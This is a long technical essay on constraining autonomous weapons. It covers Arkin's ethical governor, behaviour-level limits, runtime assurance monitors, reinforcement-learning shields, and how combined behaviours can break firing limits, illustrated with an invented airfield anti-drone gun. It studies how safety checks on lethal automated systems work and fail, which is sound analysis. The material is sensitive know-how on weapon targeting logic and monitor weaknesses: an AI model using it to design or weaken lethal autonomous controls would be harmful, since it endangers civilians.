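| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon. It estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings for every release position that would neutralise the target and violate no prohibition. It then selects the position with the lowest total. If that total is acceptable given the target's necessity, the algorithm returns the weapon and the position. Otherwise it repeats the search with the next most effective weapon, and reports failure if none is left.

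The algorithm stops at the first acceptable result, so it finds the least harmful position for one weapon but may miss a less harmful weapon. Suppose the best position for the bomb would kill one civilian and the best position for a missile would kill nobody. If one death counts as low collateral damage, the algorithm chooses the bomb for a target of necessity 2 and never tries the missile. Something similar may have happened with the taxi. According to the table, a missile endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so it might have spared the people inside, but the algorithm had already accepted the bomb.

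A commander might reasonably choose the bomb despite the added risk to the taxi. If each missile had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four would neutralise the convoy 59% of the time, against 90% for a single bomb. In the prototype nobody makes that decision, because the order in which the program tries the weapons determines which one it uses. Arkin told Weng that the aim was to find a weapon that is sufficient for the target and does no more damage than necessary. To do that, the program would need a minimum effectiveness, set by the commander, and would then have to compare the harm from every weapon that meets it.

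The published pseudocode also contains a smaller mistake. Read literally, it compares the limit with the harm at the last position tried instead of the lowest harm found. This is overly cautious, since the lowest harm can't exceed the harm at the last position, but it could make the program reject a usable weapon.

### What one checkpoint gains and loses

With a governor, inspectors can focus on one program and one list of constraints. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a separate check like this does not become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller. An army could therefore add a governor to a weapon it already owns, or give the airfield gun new tracking software without verifying its limits again. This holds only if the gun can fire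 only through the governor and the new software does not alter the data that the governor receives.

Arkin also told Weng that explicit rules have an advantage over neural networks, which may produce good results but can't explain them to a person afterwards.

A single error can defeat a single check. If a clerk types 30 metres instead of 300 into limit 3, nothing between the governor and the trigger will catch the mistake. A majority vote among three identical governors protects against a broken chip, but all three contain the same wrong number. The nuclear industry has the same problem. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, identifies software faults shared by every identical copy as the main way that several digital control systems fail together. The established defence is diversity of design, which for the gun could mean a second check that another team writes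 from the original orders.

A governor also intervenes late. Suppose an attack drone crosses open fields towards the terminal. The engaging behaviour waits for it to come within 500 metres, where the gun is more accurate. By then the drone is in front of the terminal, so limit 4 blocks every shot and the drone gets through. An engaging behaviour with limit 4 built in could have fired earlier, while the drone was still over the fields.

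The governor depends on the same perception system as the controller, so a wrong identification affects both. Arkin and colleagues conceded that existing technology could not identify targets accurately in most situations.

The group designed another component, the ethical adaptor, to reduce the harm from such errors. After an attack, it compares the governor's predicted collateral damage with the damage that people and sensors observe. When the observed damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number that the group called guilt. As the number grows, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, the governor predicted that a bomb would harm no civilians, but it killed two and badly damaged a building.

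The adaptor can make repeating a mistake less likely, but it acts only after someone has died or a building has been destroyed. The group also chose the adaptor's weights arbitrarily and scaled guilt down for more important missions, so the same mistake disables fewer weapons on those missions.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers use a similar arrangement, which they call runtime assurance. The best-known design is Simplex, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 publication by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has three parts:

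- a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee
- a simple safe controller
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update software while a system was running. The 2025 paper describes two implementations in which the high-performance part relies on machine learning.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

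A monitor like this has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, from which the controller can also avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has hit nothing, so it is in the constraint set, but it can't stop in time and is outside the safe set. In symbols, a set C_S inside the constraint set is safe under a given controller if

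x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

where x(t) is the state of the system at time t. In words, a system that starts in the set stays in it.

The governor's task is easier than this before a shot, because a weapon can always hold fire and doing so takes effect immediately. After the shot, the governor has no safe action left, because nobody can recall a round if an airliner turns towards it. The 300 metres in limit 3 therefore cover the round's whole flight.

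*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a system that intervenes more gently, installed on VISTA, a modified F-16. The system continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight. The pilot has full control as long as that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft comfortably within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the system blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more and more weight. In fourteen scenarios flown over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, the system kept the aircraft within set limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

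Blending could help a gun to aim, but it can't apply to the trigger, because a gun either fires or doesn't. The team's way of testing the limits is more useful here. They used a real aircraft and a pilot who was working against the system, whereas the governor was tested in two simulated missions with correct inputs.

Standards for runtime assurance are also emerging. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) identifies ASTM International's standard F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance. According to the paper, runtime assurance is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove properties of neural networks. *GURU* reports that two other standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly developing a standard for aviation systems with learned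 components.

These successes don't transfer directly to weapons. Instruments can measure an aircraft's altitude and g-force, and engineers have good models of how the aircraft moves. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantees don't hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. A governor has to establish whether a vehicle is military, who is near it and how much its destruction matters. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that when a monitor has to make decisions under uncertainty, verifying it may be at least as hard as verifying the complex controller it supervises. Limits 4, 5 and 6 of the airfield gun are close to the aviation case because they concern a bearing, a clock and a count, while limits that depend on recognising people or weighing lives are very different from it.

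Hobbs and colleagues also intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace that confidence. Pairing a governor with a controller that attacks every identified enemy was a fair test, but it would be a bad way to build a weapon.

### Whether a governor makes a weapon ethical

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the whole idea of a central check and argues that the comparison with Watt's steam engine is dangerously misleading. The engine's owner wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. The army that designs and operates a robot also wants to win, and the robot's limits will sometimes get in the way. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in the interview *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that impartial rules would occasionally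 favour the enemy, so the military would install an interpretation of them that favoured itself.

Arkin replied in Communications of the ACM that armies have their own reasons to obey the law. Violations can lead to war crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and turn local people against the force. So armies train soldiers in the law of war, and he thinks their robots should follow it too. But he said the Army's funding for him was far smaller than his earlier defence grants, and suggested that this might reflect the Army's level of enthusiasm. The conflict of interest is therefore real, though it doesn't show that an effective governor is impossible.

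Matthias also holds that a governor is based on a mistaken view of morality, one that treats ethics as the correction of deviations from a reference action and leaves out conscience and dissent. He pointed out to Reisener and Lehr that some Germans under the Nazis saved lives by refusing orders, while a programmable robot would have carried out even the most immoral ones. A governor can block an order only if the order breaks a rule that somebody has loaded, so it gives no protection against criminal leaders if the same command writes both the orders and the rules.

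Arkin uses "ethical" more modestly, to describe a robot that complies with human ethical and social norms, including the law where it applies. He and his colleagues argue that the law of war already contains a good deal of compassion, because it protects civilians, the wounded and others who are not fighting. Arkin's definition is a reasonable description of what a governor enforces, but it doesn't supply the judgement that Matthias finds missing. "Ethical governor" is a poor name, and calling the governor a compliance check would avoid some of the argument.

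Matthias's complaint about contradictory rules is less convincing. The rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin reproduced in a book, protect civilians and civilian objects but also make aircraft flying in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Matthias concludes that the rules would allow the robot to shoot down a civil airliner. But under Arkin's permission-to-fire rule, the protection of civilians would be a prohibition and take precedence. The contradiction endangers the airliner only if the people writing the rules leave out the prohibition or the robot fails to recognise the aircraft as civil.

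Matthias's most practical point is that a small group of developers writes the code in secret, so neither the public nor the enemy, who has an obvious interest in it, can check what the robot will do. He wants independent third parties to design these modules under democratic control. Outside inspection would be easier with a governor than with limits spread through a controller, because inspectors would have only one program to read. Matthias accepts that a machine might behave better than a human soldier if all such conditions were met, but he does not think they could be met in the real world.

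A post on the University of Oxford politics blog objects that in a fully autonomous drone, an algorithm's calculation replaces the human decision to kill. This resembles the ICRC's moral argument. Better inspection would not answer the objection, and a governor does not answer it either, because the governor is another algorithm.

Arkin's broadest reply to his critics is to restrict where the machines operate. He told Weng that nobody can yet capture all human morality or all the laws of war, and that such robots should work only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would use them only in high-intensity combat between states, not in counter-insurgency. A narrow mission shortens the list of constraints, but those that apply inside a building are among the hardest for a machine to evaluate. The robot may meet soldiers, residents and wounded people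 at a few metres' range, and it has to recognise a surrender within seconds.

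## Limiting what each behaviour can produce

A governor lets the engaging behaviour propose any shot, then checks the proposal. Arkin's 2007 report also describes ethical behavioral control, a design in which no behaviour ever proposes a forbidden shot. Briggs illustrates the governor with Watt's steam engine and compares ethical behavioral control to not shovelling in too much coal in the first place.

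### The requirement on a single behaviour

In Arkin's notation the requirement is

∀ s_j: β_i(s_j) → (r_ij ∉ R_l-unethical)

The index i identifies the behaviour and j the situation, so r_ij is the response of behaviour i in situation j. R_l-unethical is the set of forbidden lethal responses, the single-behaviour counterpart of P_l-unethical. The arrow means "produces", not "implies". The formula means that behaviour i never produces a forbidden lethal response in any situation it can recognise.

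The governor's requirement applies to ρ, the overall response. The requirement on each behaviour applies a stage earlier, to the proposals that the coordination function combines into ρ. Even if every behaviour meets this requirement, the permitted proposals can still combine into an unacceptable response, for example if tracking swings the barrel during a burst.

A single behaviour may detect less than the gun's sensors can. If the engaging behaviour receives only the drone's class, certainty, position and speed, it responds the same way whether an airliner or empty sky is behind the drone, yet it could still technically satisfy the formula. The designer therefore has to expand the behaviour's inputs before limiting its responses.

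### Building the limits into the engaging behaviour

Engineers first need to find every behaviour that can lead to a shot. They can trace the software backwards from the trigger and list each routine that can send it a command. On the airfield gun, the list would include the routine for engaging targets. If the manufacturer also supplied a routine that fires a round to empty the chamber after a jam, that routine would need limits too, because the round can kill even though it isn't meant as an attack.

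Next the engineers list what triggers each of these behaviours. The weapon engages an object when the perception system identifies it as a small drone with a certainty of at least 0.9. The clearing routine runs when the weapon jams, which can happen with the barrel pointing anywhere, including at the terminal.

They then attach the constraints that apply. All six apply to the engaging behaviour, and most need data it did not have before.

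| Limit | Data the engaging behaviour needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Obligation to engage | the perimeter; whether the tower has declared an attack |
| 2. Expected flights | the current list of flights |
| 3. Crewed aircraft | position, class and certainty of every other airborne object; the age of the radar data |
| 4. Terminal sector | the bearings of the terminal |
| 5. Duration | the time since the latest declaration |
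| 6. Number | engagements since the declaration; rounds fired in the current one |

The clearing routine is never allowed to fire. Arkin's permission-to-fire rule allows a shot only if at least one obligation requires it, and limit 1 requires shots only at drones. A crew member therefore has to clear the jam by hand.

The last step is to make each behaviour return the null response, ∅, whenever a condition is uncertain. Arkin's threshold rule already does this for the target's identity, and the engineers extend it to every other condition. If the link to the tower is down, the behaviour has no current data on whether the tower has declared an attack, so it returns ∅. Limit 2 needs an additional check because, if the list of expected flights fails to load, every object passes a test that only looks for its absence from the list. The condition should therefore be that today's list is present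 and the object is not on it.

The finished behaviour follows this rule, where b is the burst it would otherwise propose:

- β_engage(s) = b, if complete and current data confirm that b satisfies all six limits
- β_engage(s) = ∅, otherwise

In the earlier case of a light aircraft 250 metres from the line of fire, the engaging behaviour returns ∅ while the tracking behaviour keeps the barrel on the drone. The gun does not fire, as would also be the case with a governor, but here the coordination function never receives a lethal proposal.

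### Refusing a shot or choosing a better one

An engineer who adds those conditions to the end of the existing code only builds a small governor inside the behaviour. The gun would still fail to fire at the attack drone crossing the fields when it could, because the behaviour would still wait for a shot at 500 metres that limit 4 forbids.

To do better, the engineer has to make the behaviour compare the bursts that the limits allow now with those they will allow over the next few seconds, and pick the best. Suppose a burst has a 60% chance of hitting at 500 metres and a 30% chance at 700. If limit 4 will forbid the shot at 500 metres, waiting for it gains nothing, while two bursts at about 700 metres, over the fields, would have a 51% chance of hitting at least once (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

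Predicting blocked shots can also lead to hurried shots at long range. If the behaviour predicts that an approaching airliner will block its shot in four seconds, it will favour firing now, at longer range and with less time to confirm what the target is. All such shots are within the limits as written, so a commander who wants to prevent them has to add a limit on range or a minimum tracking time.

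### How far anyone has taken the idea

Arkin's project ended without an implementation of this design. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), recommends building constraints into behaviours from the start, as well as suppressing forbidden responses afterwards. But it lists the governor, the guilt mechanism and a "responsibility advisor" as the implemented components. The advisor tells an operator before a mission who will be responsible for the use of the weapon. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) still listed behavioural control as part of the architecture, but the demonstration videos Arkin offered covered the governor, operator overrides and moral emotions.

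Later work has mostly built on the governor. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Arkin and a colleague rebuilt it for healthcare, where it monitors interactions between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects, which uses both a learned estimate of risk and a check against written rules.

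*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a framework, built earlier by two of its authors, that constrains which plans the software agent in charge of an autonomous vehicle can select. This may be the closest work to Arkin's other design. It puts the limits inside the controller, but they apply to the choice between plans, not to what each behaviour can produce.

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of Arkin's behaviour-level limits for an armed robot. Weapons in service may still use such limits, since manufacturers seldom publish their control software. One likely reason for the research gap is that attaching a governor to an existing robot is easier than rewriting the robot's behaviours to include limits.

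### The two designs compared

| | Governor | Behaviour-level limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the limits bound | the overall response ρ | each behaviour's proposal |
| Information at hand | the final command, plus all the evidence collected for the check | what the designer has given that behaviour; usually not what the others are proposing |
| Copies of each rule | one | one in every behaviour that can fire |
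| What one defect does | can let through a forbidden shot from any behaviour | can let through a forbidden shot from the behaviour that contains it |
| What engineers must recheck after a change | the governor, if a limit or its input data change | any new or altered behaviour that can fire; all of them if a shared limit changes |
| Effect on the mission | may block a shot when it is too late to find another | can choose a permitted shot in time, if the designer wrote it to plan ahead |

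The number of copies of a limit matters more as a weapon gains behaviours. Suppose a later version of the gun has three behaviours that can fire, one for single drones, one for swarms and one for drones on the ground. The commander widens the no-fire sector around the terminal from 10 degrees to 15, and an engineer updates the first two behaviours but misses the third. The gun could then fire at a drone on the ground in the newly added part of the sector, and testing will reveal the error only if it includes a drone on the ground near the sector's edge.

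Storing the limit once and having every behaviour read it removes the risk of forgetting to update a copy. However, a wrong number in the shared limit affects all three behaviours, just as it would in a governor. With separate copies, a mistake in one affects only the behaviour that uses it, but the copies are hard to keep consistent because each must be updated separately.

For a gun with a single behaviour that can fire, built-in limits take little work to add and let the gun take them into account when planning. If many behaviours can fire, a governor is much easier to maintain. A weapon can also have both, as Arkin's group expected of a system for real use. Besides adding a second check, having both makes faults easier to find. If every behaviour keeps to its limits, the governor should have nothing to block, so each block in its log points to a defect in a behaviour or to proposals that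 combined badly. With a governor alone, blocks are routine and much less informative.

### Shields for controllers that learn

Both designs are meant for behaviours that a person has written. In reinforcement learning, the program instead learns its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually adjusts the policy. While it learns, it will try bad actions as well as good ones.

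*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed protecting such a system with a shield, a separate program that engineers compute in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the learner's choice if it would violate the specification. A shield that corrects choices is close to a governor. One that supplies the list resembles behaviour-level limits, because the controller can only choose among permitted actions, although the rule is still in one place.

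The shield also blocks any action that breaks no limit now but would make a later violation unavoidable. This keeps the system within what is termed the "safe set" in runtime assurance.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give exact definitions for cases in which the outcome of an action is uncertain. They start from the risk of taking action a in state s. In slightly simplified notation:

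risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p_min(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of later ending up in an unsafe state from s′. The risk is the chance of ending up in an unsafe state if the controller takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. People set a threshold, δ (delta), for acceptable risk.

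- A pre-shield offers the controller only the actions with risk(s, a) ≤ δ.
- A post-shield lets the chosen action through if its risk is at most δ, and otherwise replaces it with a fallback action.

The table applies this to the airfield gun, with "a round hits a crewed aircraft" as the unsafe state and a threshold of 0.001. The figures are invented.

| Action | Risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
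| Fire 20 rounds | 0.02 | no |
| Fire 5 rounds | 0.0005 | yes |
| Hold fire | 0 | yes |

A pre-shield lets the controller choose between the short burst and holding fire. With a post-shield, the controller may choose 20 rounds, and the fallback then determines what the gun does. If the fallback is a fixed safe action, the gun holds fire, even though a short burst was permitted. Pranger and Könighofer also allow a fallback that picks the safe action to which the controller assigns the highest value, which here might be the five rounds.

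The two kinds of shield need much the same preparation. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes building a shield that corrects actions by choosing one from the list the other kind would offer.

### What counts as unsafe

When no action is within the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield offers the least risky actions available. This is sensible for an aircraft or a car, since the controller has to do something. For a gun, the result depends on how the engineers define "unsafe". If it means only harm that the gun does, holding fire carries no risk, so the shield always has a safe action to offer.

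Suppose instead that the engineers also count a successful drone attack as unsafe. Holding fire might then carry a risk of 0.4 and firing a risk of 0.1, both far above the threshold. The shield, which was meant to limit lethal force, would allow only firing, even if most of that 0.1 came from the chance of hitting an airliner close to the line of fire. Defending the airfield should therefore be part of the reward or the obligations rather than the safety specification.

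The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so risk can build up. In a code example, Pranger and Könighofer set it at 0.05. A controller that took 14 actions, each with an independent 5% risk, would have a 51% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁴), even though the shield had permitted every action. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a related criticism of governors and similar designs, which judge individual actions or short plans, and proposes tracking how far a system's conduct departs from the acceptable over a whole course of action. On the airfield gun, limit 6 partly limits this build-up. With one burst per engagement, three engagements at a risk of 0.001 each carry a total risk of about 0.003 before the tower has to declare a new attack.

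### What happens when a controller learns within limits

Limits can be applied while a controller is learning (a pre-shield) or only after it has been trained (a post-shield). *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two on simulated systems that included a cruise control and an oil pump, and reports that the pre-shielded agents performed better. One would expect this, because a controller that learns with a restricted list of actions learns the best way to work within it, while a controller corrected afterwards may keep following a plan that the shield interrupts.

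*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) shows in detail how to get this effect. In simulation, a program learned to control a hypersonic aircraft using only actions that were safe for the next step and kept the aircraft in a region from which it could continue. This restriction, called a mask, also applied when the program estimated each action's value. That value depends partly on what the controller can do next, so the estimate left out every later action that the mask would forbid.

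Whether the calculation includes forbidden shots determines whether the airfield gun fires at the drone on its way to the terminal. If it includes them, waiting appears valuable because of the accurate shot at 500 metres, so the controller learns to wait for a shot that the mask then forbids. If it leaves them out, waiting has little value and the controller learns to fire over the fields. In that case, training finds the better shot, which an engineer would otherwise have had to write into the engaging behaviour by hand.

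A shield that corrects actions can also mislead the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the critic, the part of the program that estimates how good actions are, on the executed action. Suppose the controller proposes a burst towards an airliner, the shield makes it hold fire, and the airliner lands safely. If the critic credits the safe landing to the proposed burst, it will learn that firing at airliners does no harm.

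*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses masks for a non-lethal task, keeping a program within the many constraints of dividing work along an assembly line. Pranger and Könighofer report, however, that shielding has had few applications in reinforcement learning research, which they attribute to a lack of convenient software and the effort of writing the model a shield needs. Their new tool addresses the software problem, and they demonstrate it in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square.

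A weapon's surroundings are much harder to model than a grid. For the gun, engineers would have to specify how drones, airliners and light aircraft can move, and how likely each move is. The tool lets them replace those probabilities with an opponent that always makes the worst possible move, so the guarantee holds for every move the model allows. But if every light aircraft in the model turns straight into the line of fire, the shield will forbid most shots when air traffic is heavy.

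### One network in place of separate behaviours

So far the gun has had behaviours that people can name. A manufacturer could instead train a single neural network that takes in the radar and camera data and returns commands for the barrel and the trigger. The same numerical weights in that network may help it to track, fire and stand down. An engineer who wants to limit the engaging behaviour can't find it, because no separate part of the network produces it.

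When there is only one behaviour, the coordination function in Arkin's formulas has nothing to combine, so the behaviour's response r is the overall response ρ, leaving the gain aside. The requirements in his two designs, one on each behaviour and one on the whole system, are then the same. Engineers can still decide whether a limit acts before or after the network chooses, and whether it is in place during training.

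Engineers can limit a network's output without understanding how the network works. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that their guarantees depend on the learning program's inputs and outputs, largely regardless of its inner workings. If the network scores each possible action, a mask can remove the forbidden ones before the program selects the highest score. This method suits the trigger, which has only a few settings. For a continuous quantity such as the barrel's turning speed, the textbook suggests a projection, which replaces a forbidden command with a permitted one, typically the nearest.

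The mask still needs facts about the situation. In a controller with separate parts, the perception system supplies them as a class and a certainty, such as "crewed aircraft, 0.95". A network that goes straight from camera data to trigger commands may never produce either. Pranger and Könighofer's tool requires users to supply a function that translates each observation into the terms of the safety model. For the gun, that function would have to recognise aircraft in radar and camera data. The manufacturer would therefore need a second perception system just for the mask, and the reliability of the limits would depend on it.

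Another approach is to penalise forbidden shots during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tested penalties of up to 1,000 for safety violations as an alternative to its shield. A penalty can make forbidden actions rarer, but the network can still produce them. A penalty alone therefore cannot guarantee that the weapon meets Arkin's requirement, which allows no exceptions in any situation that the weapon can recognise.

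Changing the rules also causes problems. If the commander widens the no-fire sector from 10 degrees to 15, engineers can update the mask in minutes, and the gun will immediately stop firing into the wider sector. But the network learned under the old mask, so until somebody retrains it, it may again wait for shots that the new mask will always block. Removing the mask is worse, because a network that trained behind one from the start has never tried a forbidden shot and so has had no chance to learn that such shots are bad. Its scores for them are arbitrary, and without the mask one of them could be the highest.

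Engineers who want a local limit can train separate networks for tracking, engaging and standing down, and mask the output of the engaging network. They lose any benefit of training one network on all three tasks, and they again need a coordination function to combine the outputs.

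## What happens when limited behaviours are combined

Arkin's requirement limits what each behaviour can propose to the coordination function, but the gun carries out the function's output. Whether that output also stays within limits depends on how the function combines proposals and what each behaviour's limit covers.

### Picking one proposal

If the coordination function always picks one behaviour's proposal and passes it on unchanged, ρ equals some r_ij. Since no r_ij is a forbidden lethal response, ρ isn't one either. This holds however many behaviours the gun has, for any limit that a single response can satisfy or break by itself, such as a list of permitted targets, a no-fire sector or a maximum burst.

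"Unchanged" has to apply to the whole response. The tracking behaviour may follow a drone across the front of the terminal, because turning the barrel kills nobody, while the engaging behaviour outputs a command to fire a burst at another drone over the fields. Both responses are permissible, but if the function combines the bearing from tracking with the trigger command from engaging, the gun fires at the terminal. Gains can cause a similar problem, since a gain of 2 turns a permitted burst of 20 rounds into one of 40.

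Some robots use a vote instead. Each behaviour scores every possible command, and the coordination function picks the command with the highest weighted total. If a behaviour only gives a forbidden bearing a low score, high scores from other behaviours can outweigh it. The limit is sure to hold only if engineers remove forbidden commands before the scores are added up.

### When an average stays within the limits

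If the coordination function averages proposals, a limit carries over for certain only when the permitted set is convex, which means that it contains every point between any two of its points:

if x and y are permitted and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, then w·x + (1 − w)·y is permitted

The average of two permitted bearings is always permitted if the permitted bearings form a single arc, such as 0 to 60 degrees, because that arc is convex. This is no longer guaranteed when they form two separate arcs. In an invented case, the terminal lies at a bearing of 90 degrees, and the commander permits fire from 0 to 60 degrees and from 120 to 180. One behaviour proposes a burst at a drone at 50 degrees, and another proposes one at a drone at 130. Both shots are permitted, but averaging them with equal weights gives 90 degrees, the bearing of the terminal. Any weight between 0.125 and 0.875 on the 50-degree shot also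 gives a forbidden bearing.

Averaging the behaviours' responses can produce a bad shot even when the result is permitted. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gun fires at 58 degrees, where neither behaviour has identified anything.

Most limits that protect something leave a gap in the set of permitted responses. A no-fire zone around a hospital in the middle of a permitted area makes that area non-convex, however small the zone is. Convexity is also not enough if the function adds proposals instead of averaging them. If the permitted range is 0 to 30 rounds, which is convex, two bursts of 20 average to 20 but add up to 40, which is over the limit.

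Roboticists know this problem from vehicles that a person and a program steer together. These vehicles usually use linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the two steering commands. If the operator steers left of an obstacle and the program steers right, the average can go straight into it. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, warned that linear blending can take two safe inputs and "blend the two into a collision", and that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the same point about averaging two safe trajectories. Trautman uses thought experiments to support his own rival method, but their geometry is correct whichever method one prefers.

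Some experimental evidence suggests that choosing one action works better than averaging several. In *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), two robot-control models each generated several candidate actions at every step. With the first model, executing the top-scoring candidate succeeded 67.3% of the time, against 64.9% for a weighted average of the candidates. With the second, the rates were 93.0% and 86.4%. The candidates may approach an object from different sides, in which case their average follows none of these plans. The experiment measured task success, not safety, and the difference for the first model was small.

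Averaging controllers can be safe if engineers design the weights for safety. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a provably safe blend of a main controller and a backup, even though the main controller alone drives the simulated system out of the safe region. The blend oscillated at the region's edge, where the two controllers opposed each other. Its safety depends on the particular blending function, so the result doesn't show that averaging is safe in general.

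Engineers can also choose a convex piece of the permitted set first and average only within it. In *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) do something similar for safe sets made of several convex pieces. They use the system's current state to derive a convex constraint on the next command, and tested the method in simulation with two obstacles. On the gun, the coordination function would pick one drone, which determines the arc, and then average only the small aiming corrections for that drone.

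Selection can also go wrong if the choice keeps changing. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compared a learned policy with a simple rule that re-picks the option closest to the goal at every step. On paths of nearly equal length, the rule took 143 steps and switched options 55 times, compared with 98 steps and 10 switches for the learned policy. In one case the rule ran the robot into an obstacle, probably because it had no memory of its previous choice. A gun that switches from the drone at 50 degrees to the one at 130 in the middle of a burst would sweep its fire across the terminal, so it has to stop firing before it turns.

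### A total that no single behaviour can see

The later version of the gun has separate behaviours for single drones, swarms and drones on the ground. If the commander caps the whole mission at 40 rounds and each behaviour has a limit of 20, the gun can fire 60 rounds while every behaviour stays within its own limit. Selection doesn't prevent this, because three permissible bursts can come one after another.

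The simplest remedy is to give each behaviour a fixed share of the rounds. If three behaviours get 13 rounds each, the gun can fire at most 39, which keeps it under the cap of 40. But if the only attack is by a swarm, the gun stops after 13 rounds with 27 still allowed. Unequal shares leave fewer rounds unused only if the commander correctly guesses the kind of attack.

A shared budget avoids the waste. All three behaviours draw on one counter that starts at 40, and each has to reserve its rounds before it fires. Checking the counter and subtracting from it must be a single step, because otherwise two behaviours can both read that 20 rounds remain and each fire 20. A behaviour that can't reach the counter has to hold fire.

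### Permission that goes out of date

A limit can also fail because time passes between the check and the impact. Suppose a behaviour approves a missile shot at a vehicle 8 seconds before impact, and the vehicle is moving at 15 metres a second. By the time the missile arrives, the vehicle has travelled 120 metres. A guided missile may still hit it, but nobody has checked for people around its new position. If the vehicle can turn, that position could be anywhere in a circle of about 4.5 hectares.

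Combining behaviours adds to the delay, because a proposal may have to wait for the coordination function and then for the launcher to turn. If these waits take 2 of the 8 seconds, a second check at launch reduces the error to 90 metres. Engineers have to allow for the remaining 6 seconds of flight with a safety margin, as limit 3 does, or with a way to divert the missile.

Giving old information less weight can make matters worse. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, an operator sees a passage closing and steers right, but the command arrives a second late. Linear blending gives the command little weight because it is old, and the vehicle heads for the passage. An order to stand down should count in full even if it is a second old.

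### Which limits can be local

An engineer can check whether a behaviour can enforce a limit on its own by asking whether two individually permitted responses could break the limit together. If they could, each behaviour needs a fixed share of the limit or some information about the combined response.

| Limit | Can one behaviour keep it alone? | What the behaviours otherwise need to share |
|---|---|---|
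| Type of target | yes | nothing |
| Firing arc | yes, if nothing changes the bearing afterwards | nothing |
| Total rounds or engagements | only with a fixed share | a count |
| Order of events, such as no second shot at a vehicle before a check on the first | only if no other behaviour can fire at that vehicle | a record of all shots |
| Combined harm from several weapons | only with a fixed share of the acceptable harm | one estimate that covers all planned shots |
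| Keeping one robot out of another's line of fire | only if each robot has its own zone and fires only within it | positions and planned shots |

Limits on the order of events are easy to overlook. Suppose two robots must each check before firing a second shot. One fires at a truck. The other has not fired yet, so it treats its own shot as the first and fires without checking, and a second missile hits the truck while people are helping the wounded.

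### Contracts between components

Engineers can write down what each component relies on from the others. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines an assume-guarantee contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of possible runs of the system. A component meets the contract if each of its runs in A is also in G. When the assumption A fails, the contract requires nothing of the component.

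Take limit 4, which keeps fire at least 10 degrees from the terminal. With invented figures, two contracts could secure it:

- Tracking assumes that the barrel's motor works. It guarantees that the barrel stays within 2 degrees of the approved bearing during a burst.
- Engaging assumes that the barrel stays within those 2 degrees. It guarantees that every round leaves at least 10 degrees from the terminal, and it does this by approving no bearing closer than 12.

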